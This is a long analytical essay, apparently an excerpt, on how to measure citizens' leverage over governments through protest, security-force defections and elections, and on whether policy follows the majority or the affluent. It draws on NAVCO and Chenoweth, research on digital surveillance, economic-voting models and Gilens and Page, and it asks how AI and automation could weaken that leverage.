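In *A Theory of "Late Rentierism" in the Arab States of the Gulf* (2011), the political scientist Matthew Gray described Gulf governments as responsive but undemocratic. They plan for life after oil, try to look competent and modern, and pay attention to citizens' complaints, because money alone doesn't guarantee public support. Gray argued that the older picture of rentier states, in which a ruler buys off a passive population and then ignores it, no longer fits the Gulf.

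There is good evidence for this view. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and pay. A government with nothing to fear from its people would have little reason to do this. Money also has a limited ability to prevent discontent. Justin Gengler's survey research in Bahrain found that people's economic circumstances explained little of their political discontent, while whether they were Sunni or Shia explained much more.

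The ruler decides which complaints to answer and can stop answering them, as Saudi state employees found when they lost their allowance. Citizens have some leverage over jobs and subsidies, where concessions cost the ruler only money, and much less over police powers, foreign policy or who governs. An index of responsiveness that covered only economic demands could therefore give a Gulf monarchy a fairly good score.

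The Gulf monarchies also had large rents to share among relatively few citizens. A country that had to support tens of millions of people on AI revenue might not be able to afford to be as generous, even if its rulers wanted to be.

These monarchies show that people can live comfortably for decades with very little control over their government. But none of them was ever a mature democracy. Even in Kuwait, voters could never remove the emir, who appointed the prime minister and had closed the parliament before. Kuwait still gives some reason for hope, because its elected parliament constrained ministers for years even though the state collected almost no tax. But the emir could close that parliament by decree, whereas a president or prime minister in a mature democracy would normally have to get past courts, parties and voters to do the same.

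## Mass protest and the loyalty of security forces

Kuwait's emir closed the parliament by decree, but a decree works only if police enforce it, officials apply it, and everyone else puts up with it. Mass protest is an attempt to get enough of these people to stop cooperating.

The standard account of how mass protest works comes from the political theorist Gene Sharp, and *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul 2025) summarizes it. Sharp argued that rulers depend on the routine cooperation of businesses, religious organizations, civic groups and security forces. Protesters can withdraw their own cooperation, for example by striking, which makes the country harder and more expensive to govern. They can also persuade the people the ruler relies on to stand aside or change sides.

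In Serbia in 2000, Slobodan Milošević refused to accept that he had lost an election. Miners whose coal fueled about half of the country's electricity went on strike, and the police sent to break the strike mostly let it continue. When a huge crowd then filled Belgrade, security forces ignored orders to shoot, and Milošević conceded the next day.

### What counts as a campaign and as a success

The main source of statistics on such uprisings is NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes), a dataset that the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth built with co-authors. In NAVCO, a campaign is a series of coordinated mass events with a political goal and at least 1,000 observed participants. The best-known figures cover only "maximalist" campaigns, which try to remove a country's leaders or win independence for a territory. A campaign counts as successful if it achieves its goal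 within a year of its peak and the researchers judge that the campaign caused the outcome.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) combined NAVCO with a second dataset and counted 628 maximalist campaigns from 1900 to 2019. Of the 565 that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded most often in the 1990s and much less often after 2010.

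| Decade | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Average peak participation, share of population | Nonviolent campaigns with a violent fringe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | over 40% | about 2% | 30–35% |
| 1990s | 65% | 2.7% | 30–35% |
| 2000s | over 40% | lower than in the 1990s | 30–35% |
| 2010s | under 34% | 1.3% | over half |

Violent campaigns had been losing ground since the 1970s, and only 8 percent of them succeeded in the 2010s.

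The success rate for the 2010s leaves out unfinished campaigns. A record 96 new nonviolent campaigns began that decade, and as many as 39 campaigns were still going when it ended. If all 39 had begun in the 2010s, only 57 of the 96 would have finished, about 19 of them successfully. The final success rate could then be from 20 to 60 percent, depending on how the other 39 turned out.

Newer data would settle this, but NAVCO's public version still stops at 2019. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists an extension to 2021 without a release date. Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns* also reports a decline, starting in 2001, in a related dataset that follows campaigns year by year. Harvard's Ash Center, which hosts Chenoweth's research lab, gives a much higher failure rate, with about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 defeated. It doesn't explain how it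 got this number. It may count only movements that wanted democracy, or count a movement as successful only if democracy followed.

The finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones is disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalyzed the book that made it famous, Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They found that the book misreported some results in ways that favored its argument, and that the advantage of nonviolence is not robust to modest changes in the statistical model. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026, then a working paper in August that defends the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

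For measuring citizens' leverage, whether large movements beat small ones matters more than whether unarmed movements beat armed ones. Convergence, a magazine for left-wing organizers, points out that the advantage of nonviolence in these data depends on the campaign's size. This fits Sharp's theory, since more participants can withdraw more cooperation. But Crabtree and Holbein's objection that the estimates are sensitive to factors the models leave out may apply here too. People are more willing to join a protest when the government already looks weak, so some of the largest crowds may have gathered because the government was about to fall.

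### The 3.5 percent claim

Chenoweth is best known for observing that no government had survived a challenge in which 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. An American organizer said in *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (Harvard Magazine, 2025) that the observation had become "kind of a golden rule" among activists.

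The 3.5 percent figure describes past campaigns, and Chenoweth has repeatedly warned against treating it as a target. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, reports that the uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 decisively failed even though over 6 percent of the population joined it. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5 percent. Few campaigns of any kind have, so even an almost perfect success rate among those that did is weak evidence of a threshold. A movement that got 3.5 percent of people onto the streets without wider public support would also differ from the campaigns the rule is based on.

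### Why campaigns succeed less often

Chenoweth considers several explanations and puts most weight on changes in the movements themselves. They have become smaller, and more of them have a violent fringe, which gives governments an excuse to crack down. They also rely more on marches, which people can now organize online within days, and less on strikes and other forms of noncooperation that take months to prepare. Chenoweth said on the Harvard podcast PolicyCast that there was no evidence that protests succeed on their own. *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023), a graduate student's analysis of the year-by-year data, likewise found that campaigns after 2000 mobilized fewer people and did less to cut off governments' support.

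The other main explanation is that governments have learned to repress protest more effectively. Maksimovic and Raqib (2026), in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, think both explanations are true: governments modernized repression while movements reduced their strategy to street protest. *Outpaced by Autocrats?* (2026), Review of Democracy's interview with the two, lists some of the newer methods, including tax investigations, laws that label groups with foreign funding as foreign agents, surveillance, and proxies who attack protesters. These methods are less likely than a massacre to bring more people onto the streets.

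Movements may also face more entrenched governments than before, but Chenoweth objects that observers tend to call a government unshakable until it falls and weak afterward. Chenoweth accepts that governments may have become better at anticipating and suppressing protest, but finds the changes in movements a more convincing explanation. These explanations are hard to separate, though. If the police arrest organizers before a march, or people stay home because cameras will identify them, the movement will be small and badly organized, and this effect of repression will appear in the data as a weakness of the movement.

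The shift from strikes to marches matters most for the argument about AI, because strikes give workers leverage only while their labor is needed. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and the government closed all but three checkpoints. The workers had leverage because the city needed them during an epidemic, just as Milošević needed his miners. If machines could do such jobs, people could still march, but according to Chenoweth's evidence, marching alone is less effective than striking.

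### When soldiers and police refuse

A strike by the security forces is the most dangerous kind for a ruler. *Why Civil Resistance Works* reported that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defected. This figure almost certainly refers to odds, not success rates. If 30 percent of campaigns succeeded without defections, odds 46 times as high would mean that about 95 percent succeeded with them. The exact number deserves little trust because the book was later corrected and because soldiers often change sides once they can see who will win.

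Researchers can use case studies to check the order of events. In *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011), the sociologist Sharon Nepstad compared three uprisings that succeeded (East Germany, Chile and the Philippines) with three that failed (China, Panama and Kenya). The clearest difference between the two groups was whether the security forces stayed loyal to the government.

Researchers have proposed several conditions that make defection more likely, mostly from comparing a handful of uprisings at a time:

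- **Conscription.** Conscripts come from the same families and towns as the protesters, and they have no military career to lose. Tunisia's largely conscript army did not fire on the crowds in 2011.
- **Shared ethnicity or religion.** Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruited few Shia, who are the majority of its citizens, into its security forces and hired many Sunnis from abroad. Those forces stayed loyal, which may help explain how the uprising failed despite its size.
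- **Pay and privileges.** Officers who own businesses or owe their promotion to the ruler stand to lose a lot if he falls.
- **Parallel forces.** Iran has the Revolutionary Guard and its volunteer militia alongside the regular army, so no single force can bring the government down by refusing. But an army that resents a favored rival may be quicker to abandon the ruler.

None of these factors is decisive. Syria had a conscript army in 2011, and tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, but the government sent its most trusted units against the protesters and survived for another thirteen years. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the students, so the authorities replaced him and used other units. Rulers who know which soldiers they can't trust will keep them away from the crowds, so we see fewer refusals than if they chose units at random, and conscription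 looks less important than it is.

### Uprisings since 2024

The recent cases mostly fit the link between defection and success, though they are prominent examples and can't provide a success rate.

| Uprising | What the security forces did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Police killed hundreds of people, then the army declined to fire on crowds | The prime minister fled, and the country elected a new parliament in 2026 |
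| South Korea, 2024 | Soldiers and police enforced martial law half-heartedly | Parliament ended martial law within hours and impeached the president |
| Venezuela, 2024 | Stayed loyal | President Maduro kept power after a disputed election |
| Georgia, 2024–2025 | Stayed loyal | The government stayed in office |
| Nepal, 2025 | Police shot protesters, then the army took over security and helped arrange an interim government | The prime minister resigned |
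| Madagascar, 2025 | An elite army unit joined the protesters | The president fled, and a colonel took power |
| Iran, 2026 | Stayed loyal and killed thousands of people | The government survived the protests |

South Korea is the most relevant case for rich democracies. President Yoon sent troops to parliament to stop its members from voting against martial law. Citizens blocked the troops, and several commanders did not carry out orders to drag the members out. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in 2025, it said parliament had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police were passive in carrying out their orders. Machines in their place would have followed the orders fully unless somebody had designed them not to.

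A campaign can count as a success without giving citizens more leverage. In Madagascar, the soldiers who abandoned the president kept power for themselves.

In *Defending the Vote from Authoritarians*, Cevallos, Meladze and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame for the failure of movements in Venezuela and Georgia on divided oppositions. They found such divisions in all five countries they studied but didn't compare those countries with ones where movements won. Most of Venezuela's opposition had united behind one presidential candidate, so the army's loyalty seems a better explanation there.

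Serbia had another large protest movement from late 2024, which shows how much the result can depend on the definition of success. Nearly two years of protests and university blockades followed a railway station canopy collapse that killed 16 people, according to Xinhua's *Serbia's Vucic concedes election defeat as student-led movement claims victory* (2026). In October 2026 a student-backed list won a majority in parliament and ended the ruling party's 14 years in power. The security forces never changed sides, because the movement won through an election.

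Independent monitors estimated that 275,000 to 325,000 people, or 4 to 5 percent of Serbia's population, attended the movement's rally in Belgrade in March 2025. The police counted 107,000, or 1.6 percent. If this rally was the movement's peak, the victory came 19 months later, too late to count as a success under the one-year rule. The students began by demanding documents and prosecutions and didn't call for an election until May 2025, so it is debatable when, or whether, their campaign became maximalist. Maksimovic and Raqib criticize measures of success that look only at whether a leader falls in a single round of protest.

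The main figures exclude protests with smaller demands. In June 2024 Kenya's president withdrew a bill to raise taxes after protesters stormed parliament, although police had killed dozens of people. This is a clear success if the question is whether citizens can change what a government does. But concessions may not last. Cebul notes that protesters forced Georgia's government to withdraw a foreign-agent law in 2023, and that it passed the law the following year. Researchers who count concessions should therefore check after a year or two whether they are still in place.

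### How many people have to obey

Defections show that a government needed its soldiers' cooperation only after that cooperation has been lost, so tracking the need in advance requires other measures. The easiest is the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 people, which most governments publish. The share who are conscripts gives some indication of how close the security forces are to the population. Both measures can change for unrelated reasons. South Korea's armed forces, for example, shrank by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000 in 2025, mainly because fewer young men were reaching military age.

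A better measure would be the number of people who must obey for an order to be carried out. Suppose a government has $N$ people it could use for a task and needs $K$ of them. The largest share who can refuse before the task fails is

$$r^* = 1 - \frac{K}{N}$$

Marland, the invented country from earlier, went from 40,000 soldiers to 5,000 who supervise drones. Suppose its government wants to occupy the capital against the residents' will.

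| Marland | First year | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers available ($N$) | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Soldiers needed to occupy the capital ($K$) | 30,000 | 500 |
| Share who can refuse before the order fails ($r^*$) | 25% | 90% |

The number of soldiers who must obey has fallen to a sixtieth of what it was, a much larger fall than in the total number of soldiers, which is down to an eighth. In the first year, the government had to worry about what ordinary soldiers thought, and so to some extent about what their families thought. Thirty years later, it needs 500 reliable people and can select them for their loyalty.

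Nobody publishes $K$, but researchers could estimate it for a few standard tasks, such as clearing an occupied square or enforcing a curfew in a large city. Inquiries and trials after failed crackdowns often establish who received which orders and who ignored them. The estimate should include technicians, because drones need people to maintain them, run their networks and update their software. A few engineers who could shut the system down might have more leverage than a thousand riflemen, but they would hold that leverage as individuals, and they might work for a foreign supplier.

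Surveillance can lower $K$ by preventing crowds from forming. Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as informers. Software can now do some of the monitoring. Cebul's examples of digital repression include censorship in China and Russia, internet shutdowns in India, and spyware on the phones of Mexican journalists and activists.

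Arresting an organizer at home also requires much less of the police than shooting into a crowd. It involves only a few officers, who don't have to face thousands of people who might include their relatives. Cebul and Pinckney (2021) argue that such prevention interrupts the process that leads security forces to defect, because that process depends on mass protests.

The best evidence that digital surveillance reduces unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems, and found that they arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods afterward. This is roughly what we would expect if people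 lost leverage, because a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content. But spending on public security also rose, so the technology didn't let these governments manage with smaller security budgets.

Surveillance doesn't always stop protest movements. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used phone-hacking tools and spyware against activists and journalists, but the student movement still won. Conditions in China are also unusually favorable for surveillance technology, because the government controls the courts and the internet and allows no organized opposition.

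If surveillance does prevent protests, NAVCO won't capture its full effect, because a protest that police prevent never reaches 1,000 participants and so isn't recorded even as a failure. A country that went from one failed uprising every few years to none would look calmer in the data. As in East Germany before 1989, the lack of protest would be weak evidence of what people wanted. Surveys with list experiments, which researchers also use to study tax evasion, could help by estimating how many people would protest if they thought it was safe.

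There is much less evidence on autonomous weapons. Israel dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, but people flew those drones. There is no well-documented case of a government using weapons that choose their own targets to put down a mass protest. Kulveit and colleagues' concern about such weapons is therefore an inference from how much governments have needed human enforcers in the past. Rules that require human approval for each use of force would preserve some of that need, but not much of it if one officer could approve the actions of a thousand machines.

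## Elections: whether voters remove governments, and for what

Serbia's student movement won at the polls, and voting requires much less sacrifice than striking. The leverage people get from voting depends on how often voters remove governments and on what those governments did beforehand.

The simplest measure is the turnover rate, the share of elections that the incumbent loses. Researchers also track how many votes governing parties lose, which picks up anger too weak to remove them, and how often defeated incumbents hand over power peacefully.

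Whether a party that loses votes also loses power depends on how many of its seats are competitive. Suppose a party holds 60 of 100 seats and loses 4 percentage points of the vote to its only rival in every district. Its margin in each district shrinks by 8 points. If it had won 25 seats by less than that, it falls to 35 seats and loses power. If it had won only 5 seats by less than that, it keeps 55 and stays in power. In 2024, only about one in ten races for the US House of Representatives ended with a margin under 5 points. The number of contested districts is falling, according to *Voting Out Incumbents Boosts Economic Growth, Decreases Corruption*, an opinion piece in Reason that blames the politicians who draw the boundaries.

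All of this assumes an election the government could lose. *Which Elections Can Be Lost?* (Hyde and Marinov 2012) distinguishes rules that permit competition from results that are close. An election fails this test if the government bans the opposition, allows only one legal party or puts only one choice on the ballot.

### How often governments lose

For most of the past two centuries, governments rarely lost elections, and some that lost refused to leave. Przeworski (2014) studied about 3,000 elections held since 1788 and reports that 68 countries, including China and Russia, had still not had a peaceful handover between parties after an election by 2008. Where elections continued without a coup or civil war, the first handover took nine elections on average, the second 3.4 more and the third 2.3. He argues that leaders who have seen a rival leave office safely are less afraid to do so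 themselves. Elections almost never broke down in countries with more than six past handovers. Most rich democracies passed that number long ago, which suggests they will keep holding elections but doesn't show how much those elections will decide.

Over the long run, incumbents have won about four elections out of five, according to a figure from Przeworski cited in a Jotwell book review. They have lost more often since the early 1990s. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2025) covers 2,488 national elections from 1946 to 2018, and an earlier version of the paper put turnover in recent years at about 40 percent. The study counts a defeat when the incumbent side no longer comes first. A US president's party can therefore "lose" a midterm while the president stays in office, and a European party can come second and still govern in a coalition.

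In 2024, every governing party that faced a national election in a developed country lost vote share, for the first time in almost 120 years of records, according to a Financial Times analysis that VOA cites. Worldwide, some governing parties lost office, including Britain's Conservatives after 14 years and Botswana's ruling party after nearly 60. Others, in India and Japan, lost their majorities but stayed in power. Pew Research Center's *Global Elections in 2024* points to the economy as a common theme. Across the 34 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 64 percent of adults thought their economy was in bad shape.

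Counts of incumbent defeats depend on judgment calls. The political scientist Steven Levitsky told Fortune (2024) that incumbents had lost 40 of 54 elections in Western democracies since 2020. In Italy, nearly all the large parties had governed together until 2022, and Marketplace (2024) counted the victory of the main party outside that government as a defeat for the incumbents.

Results since then have been more mixed. According to Brookings (2026), hostility to President Trump helped governing parties win in Canada and Australia in 2025. *Where is the anti-incumbent wave going?* (boz, 2025) lists further wins for incumbents in Ecuador, Jamaica, Belize and Guyana, and defeats in Suriname and Trinidad and Tobago. In April 2026 Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán, who had spent 16 years weakening the checks on his power.

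Orbán's defeat had many precedents. In *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, Hern and Jacob identified 105 elections from 1995 to 2024 in which a leader or party sought another term while democracy was eroding. The incumbents lost 41 percent of these elections in countries that were still democracies, but only 16 percent in autocracies.

### Why the turnover rate is a poor measure of leverage

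A government has a reason to serve voters if serving them badly makes it more likely to lose. Its average chance of losing doesn't capture this. The relevant quantity is the gap

$$G = P(\text{lose} \mid \text{bad term}) - P(\text{lose} \mid \text{good term})$$

The four countries below are invented.

| | Terms that go well | Chance of losing after a good term | Chance of losing after a bad term | Turnover rate | Gap, in points |
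|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictland | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 60 |
| Tossland | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Calmland | 95% | 10% | 70% | 13% | 60 |
| Fixland | 50% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 0 |

Strictland and Tossland change governments equally often, but Tossland's leaders gain nothing by governing well. Calmland and Fixland both rarely change governments, Calmland because its voters are satisfied and Fixland because its elections are rigged.

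Real countries show a similar ambiguity. *The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) compares parties that narrowly won national elections since 1945 with parties that narrowly lost. The countries where winning most helped a party stay in power beyond its term were the most democratic and the least democratic. In the most democratic countries, winners did better at the next free election, while in the least democratic they mostly kept power by making the next election unfair or not holding it. In the least democratic countries, 17 percent of elections were followed by a late election or none at all, compared with 2 percent in the most democratic.

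Even a large gap doesn't guarantee that voters get what they want. If every term in Strictland went badly, four in five governments would lose and the gap would still be 60 points. Voters would remove one party after another without finding one that could do what they wanted. In Clark and colleagues' terms, they would have nowhere better to go. A government that is almost certain to lose whatever it does also has little reason to try.

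There is some evidence that replacing governments is useful in itself. Marx and colleagues compared countries where the incumbent narrowly lost with countries where it narrowly won. Countries where the incumbent lost did better over the next four years, by 0.28 standard deviations on an index of economic performance, human development and democracy. Inflation and trade improved and perceived corruption fell, but growth did not clearly change. New leaders may try harder, or leaders may get worse the longer they stay in office. Neither explanation requires voters to have chosen the policies that followed.

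### What the economy is worth in votes

To estimate the gap, researchers need a measure of how well a term went, and they have mostly used the economy. Economic voting is the tendency of voters to reward or punish a government for the state of the economy. The basic equation is

$$V = a + b\,g - c\,\pi + \text{other factors}$$

where $V$ is the incumbent party's percentage of the vote, $g$ is economic growth and $\pi$ is inflation. In the economist Ray Fair's version for US presidential elections, which uses growth in the election year and inflation over most of the term, $b$ and $c$ are both about 0.7. Growth of 3 percent instead of zero therefore adds about 2 points to the incumbent party's share and 4 to its lead over the other party. That is more than the winner's lead in the popular vote in 2012, 2016 or 2024.

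The effect varies between countries. G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten (1993) studied 102 elections in 19 industrialized democracies and found that the economy mattered much more where responsibility was clear. Voters can more easily tell whom to blame under a single-party majority government than under a coalition or where the opposition controls a second chamber. Nadeau, Niemi and Yoshinaka (2002), in *A cross-national analysis of economic voting*, found a strong relationship using a broader index of clarity that can change from one election to the next. The evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. As Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017) point out in *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, most studies split an already small number of elections into groups, which makes it hard to tell real differences from chance.

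Raymond Duch and Randolph Stevenson's *The Economic Vote* (2008) used 163 surveys and found that when people's view of the economy got one step worse, support for the leader's party typically fell by about 5 points. Duch and Stevenson also explained why sensible voters might care less about the economy in some countries. Growth depends partly on the government's competence and partly on luck. If these vary with variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_l^2$, a voter should credit the government with a share

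$$w = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_l^2}$$

of any unexpected growth. If the variances are equal, she credits it with half. If the economy becomes more exposed to foreign shocks and the variance of luck triples, she credits it with a quarter. A country whose growth came to depend on a few foreign AI companies could therefore see economic voting weaken without voters becoming any less attentive.

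Polarization has probably weakened economic voting in the United States. Ellis and Ura (2025) found in *Partisan Polarization Mitigates Economic Voting in US Presidential Elections, 1952–2020* that the economy affected the vote less when the parties were further apart. ICPSR's *Political polarization weakens the link between the economy and voting* (2024) reports that Robert Embree found a similar pattern in state-level data and attributes it to a shrinking number of swing voters. County results suggest that unemployment lost the president's party about half as many votes at late-2000s levels of polarization as at early-1990s levels.

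Presidents care more about losing office than about losing votes. If growth had half the effect that Fair estimates, an extra 3 percentage points of growth would still change the lead by 2 percentage points, enough to have reversed the popular vote in 2024. Polarization may have concentrated leverage among the few voters still willing to switch more than it has reduced total leverage, because loyal partisans cannot credibly threaten to leave their party.

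### Short memories and shark attacks

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters punish governments for the wrong things. They claim that voters judge the economy by the last few months and blame leaders for events no leader controls. They estimate that President Woodrow Wilson lost about 3 points in New Jersey's beach counties after sharks killed four people off the state in July 1916. They also estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. If they are right, the gap in the table above partly reflects luck, which gives leaders no reason to govern better.

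The shark result has not held up well. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) collected data on fatal shark attacks throughout US history and found little systematic evidence that they hurt the president's party. The New Jersey estimate was also smaller under other reasonable methods. Achen and Bartels replied that most attacks caused far less panic than those of 1916. A related finding, that incumbents gain votes when the local college football team wins shortly before an election, has also been challenged. Fowler and Pablo Montagnes (2015) found that the apparent effect was no stronger where people cared more about college football, and concluded that it was probably due to chance.

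Votes after disasters are harder to interpret, because voters can see from a flood how well the government prepared and responded. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on prevention, although prevention saved far more money. Voters were responding to something the government did, but they rewarded the less cost-effective policy.

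Researchers also disagree about whether voters can recognize economic luck. Voters in many countries tend to remove governments during recessions even when the recessions came from abroad, though countries with more experienced and better-educated voters are better at recognizing this. *Voting and the macroeconomy* (Maloney and Pickering, 2011) found that voters in OECD countries rewarded a strong growth trend over the whole term rather than a temporary boom.

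The evidence for short memories is stronger, at least in the United States. The economist Douglas Hibbs's "bread and peace" equation gives recent quarters more weight. With rounded coefficients, it is

$$V = 46 + 3.6\,\frac{\sum_{j=0}^{14} 0.9^{\,j}\, g_{-j}}{\sum_{j=0}^{14} 0.9^{\,j}} - 0.05\,F$$

Here $g_{-j}$ is the annualized growth of real disposable income per person $j$ quarters before the election, and $F$ is the number of American soldiers killed in certain wars, per million people. The last year before the election makes up 27 percent of the 15 quarters but gets 43 percent of the weight. Hibbs fitted the equation to little more than a dozen elections, so the exact weights are uncertain. Achen and Bartels think voters forget even faster.

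Healy and Gabriel Lenz (2014) found in experiments that people meant to judge the whole term but used its last year as a shortcut. Most of this bias disappeared when they saw easily understood figures for overall growth. Better public information might therefore help voters judge the whole term. Without it, a state that paid most people's incomes could freeze payments for three years, raise them in the fourth and get much of the credit for a generous term.

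### If output grows but wages do not

In most past elections, output and ordinary incomes moved in roughly the same direction, so it mattered little which one voters were rewarding. Automation could raise output without raising ordinary incomes. Suppose 90 households earn $50,000 each and 10 earn $150,000. Over a four-year term, AI profits raise the income of each of the 10 to $210,000, while the other 90 incomes stay the same. Average income rises 10 percent, or about 2.4 percent a year. Hibbs's equation predicts that the incumbent party would win about 55 percent of the vote in peacetime if voters respond to average income, but 46 percent if they respond to what most households gained.

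The first case would weaken citizens' leverage, because a government could win elections by enriching a tenth of the population. Some evidence supports this case. In *Unequal Democracy* (2008), Bartels found that American voters at all income levels responded to election-year income growth among the rich. Timothy Hicks, Alan Jacobs and J. Scott Matthews (2016) found a similar bias across 15 rich democracies.

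In the US election of 2024, by contrast, growth was strong and economists were positive about the economy (Sheppard 2025), but voters were unhappy with it and the governing party lost. Trump gained slightly more in counties where prices had risen faster, particularly poorer ones (Petrova 2026, *Donald Trump gained 2024 votes in areas where inflation was worse*). But people see prices every week, so they notice inflation more easily than wages that grow more slowly than profits.

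Researchers could track whether voters respond to their own living standards by adding median household income to models that predict the vote from output. If governments lost votes when output grew but median income did not, that would be a good sign for citizens' leverage. If output came to predict the vote and median income did not, elections could still look competitive even though most voters' living standards no longer affected the result. The measure should also separate wages from state payments, because a government that sets people's incomes directly can expect them to vote based on how much it pays.

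### The US midterms of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). AI was a newly prominent issue, mainly because of data centers. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned for tough rules on data centers (PBS News, 2026, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*). Well-funded groups that favor faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

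Whether AI cost Republicans their seats is less clear. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts 13 "AI boosters" among 15 defeated House Republicans. Without the same figure for Republicans who won, this count can't show that boosters were more likely to lose. If 85 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 of any 15 to be boosters. The president's party has also lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except those of 1998 and 2002. Trump's approval had already fallen sharply in 2025 because of high prices and pessimism about the economy, according to Brookings' *The economy weakened support for President Trump in 2025* (2026). According to the newsletter Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

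The local votes come closest to a direct decision about AI. Mathis (2026) notes in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* that several communities voted to restrict data centers. In a May 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their own community.

The change of party in Congress may affect AI policy less than the size of the victory suggests. Newsweek's scorecard rates members from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Voters who wanted a different policy on AI and jobs therefore replaced many members with others who, on average, held similar views.

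The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and its bills will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The new governors may be able to act sooner. If, in two years, data centers in Texas, Ohio and Georgia face stricter rules than data centers in similar states where the winners didn't promise them, that would be much better evidence of voters' leverage than the number of seats that changed hands.

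## Whether policy follows the majority or the well-off

Data-center rules in three states would test government responsiveness on a single issue, while political scientists have tried to measure it across many. Their best-known finding is that the US government responds to well-off Americans and organized interests but hardly at all to average citizens. If that is right, most Americans had little leverage over policy even before AI.

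The finding comes from Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, and rests on a dataset that Martin Gilens and his assistants built in four steps:

1. They collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored a specific change in federal policy. The analysis uses 1,779 of them.
2. They estimated support among people with low, median and high incomes (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles). Surveys group incomes differently, so Gilens fitted a curve to each survey's answers and read off the three points.
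3. They searched news reports and government records to find out whether the change happened within four years.
4. They recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed it.

Gilens and Page then estimated

$$A_i = \alpha + \beta_M M_i + \beta_R R_i + \beta_G G_i + e_i$$

Here $A_i$ is 1 if the government adopted proposal $i$ and 0 if it didn't. $M_i$ is support among people at the median income, $R_i$ is support among people at the 90th income percentile, and $G_i$ is the balance of interest groups, all measured from 0 to 1. Each $\beta$ is how much adoption depends on one of these three when the other two stay the same, and $e_i$ is everything else.

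| Estimated effect on adoption | Each group alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences seem to affect policy only when the analysis leaves out the preferences of the affluent. With the other groups neutral, a proposal had an 18 percent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favored it and a 45 percent chance if four in five did. The chance stayed at about 30 percent however many average citizens were in favor. But the model's three measures together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so the model leaves out most of what determines whether a proposal is adopted.

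### The few proposals that separate the groups

Suppose the affluent and people on median incomes agree on 900 of 1,000 proposals, and the government does what they want on 600 of those. Only the other 100 proposals can be used to test which group has more influence. If the government sides with each group half the time, each gets its way on 650 proposals. If it always sides with the affluent, they get their way on 700, while people on median incomes still get their way on 600, or 60 percent, from a government that ignores them. With only 100 disagreements, chance alone could move either group's share of wins on them by ten percentage points.

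*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on 1,594 of 1,779 policy proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This contradicts Gilens and Page's statement that majorities who disagree with the affluent "generally lose".

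It doesn't show that the middle had nearly equal influence, though. Of its 87 wins, 67 were proposals that failed, and most proposals in the United States fail no matter who supports them. The middle opposed 107 of the 185 proposals and favored 78. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted a third of the proposals at random, the middle would have won about 53 percent of the time, slightly more often than it did. Proposals that the affluent favored and the middle opposed also passed more often (37 percent) than those that the middle favored and the affluent opposed (26 percent).

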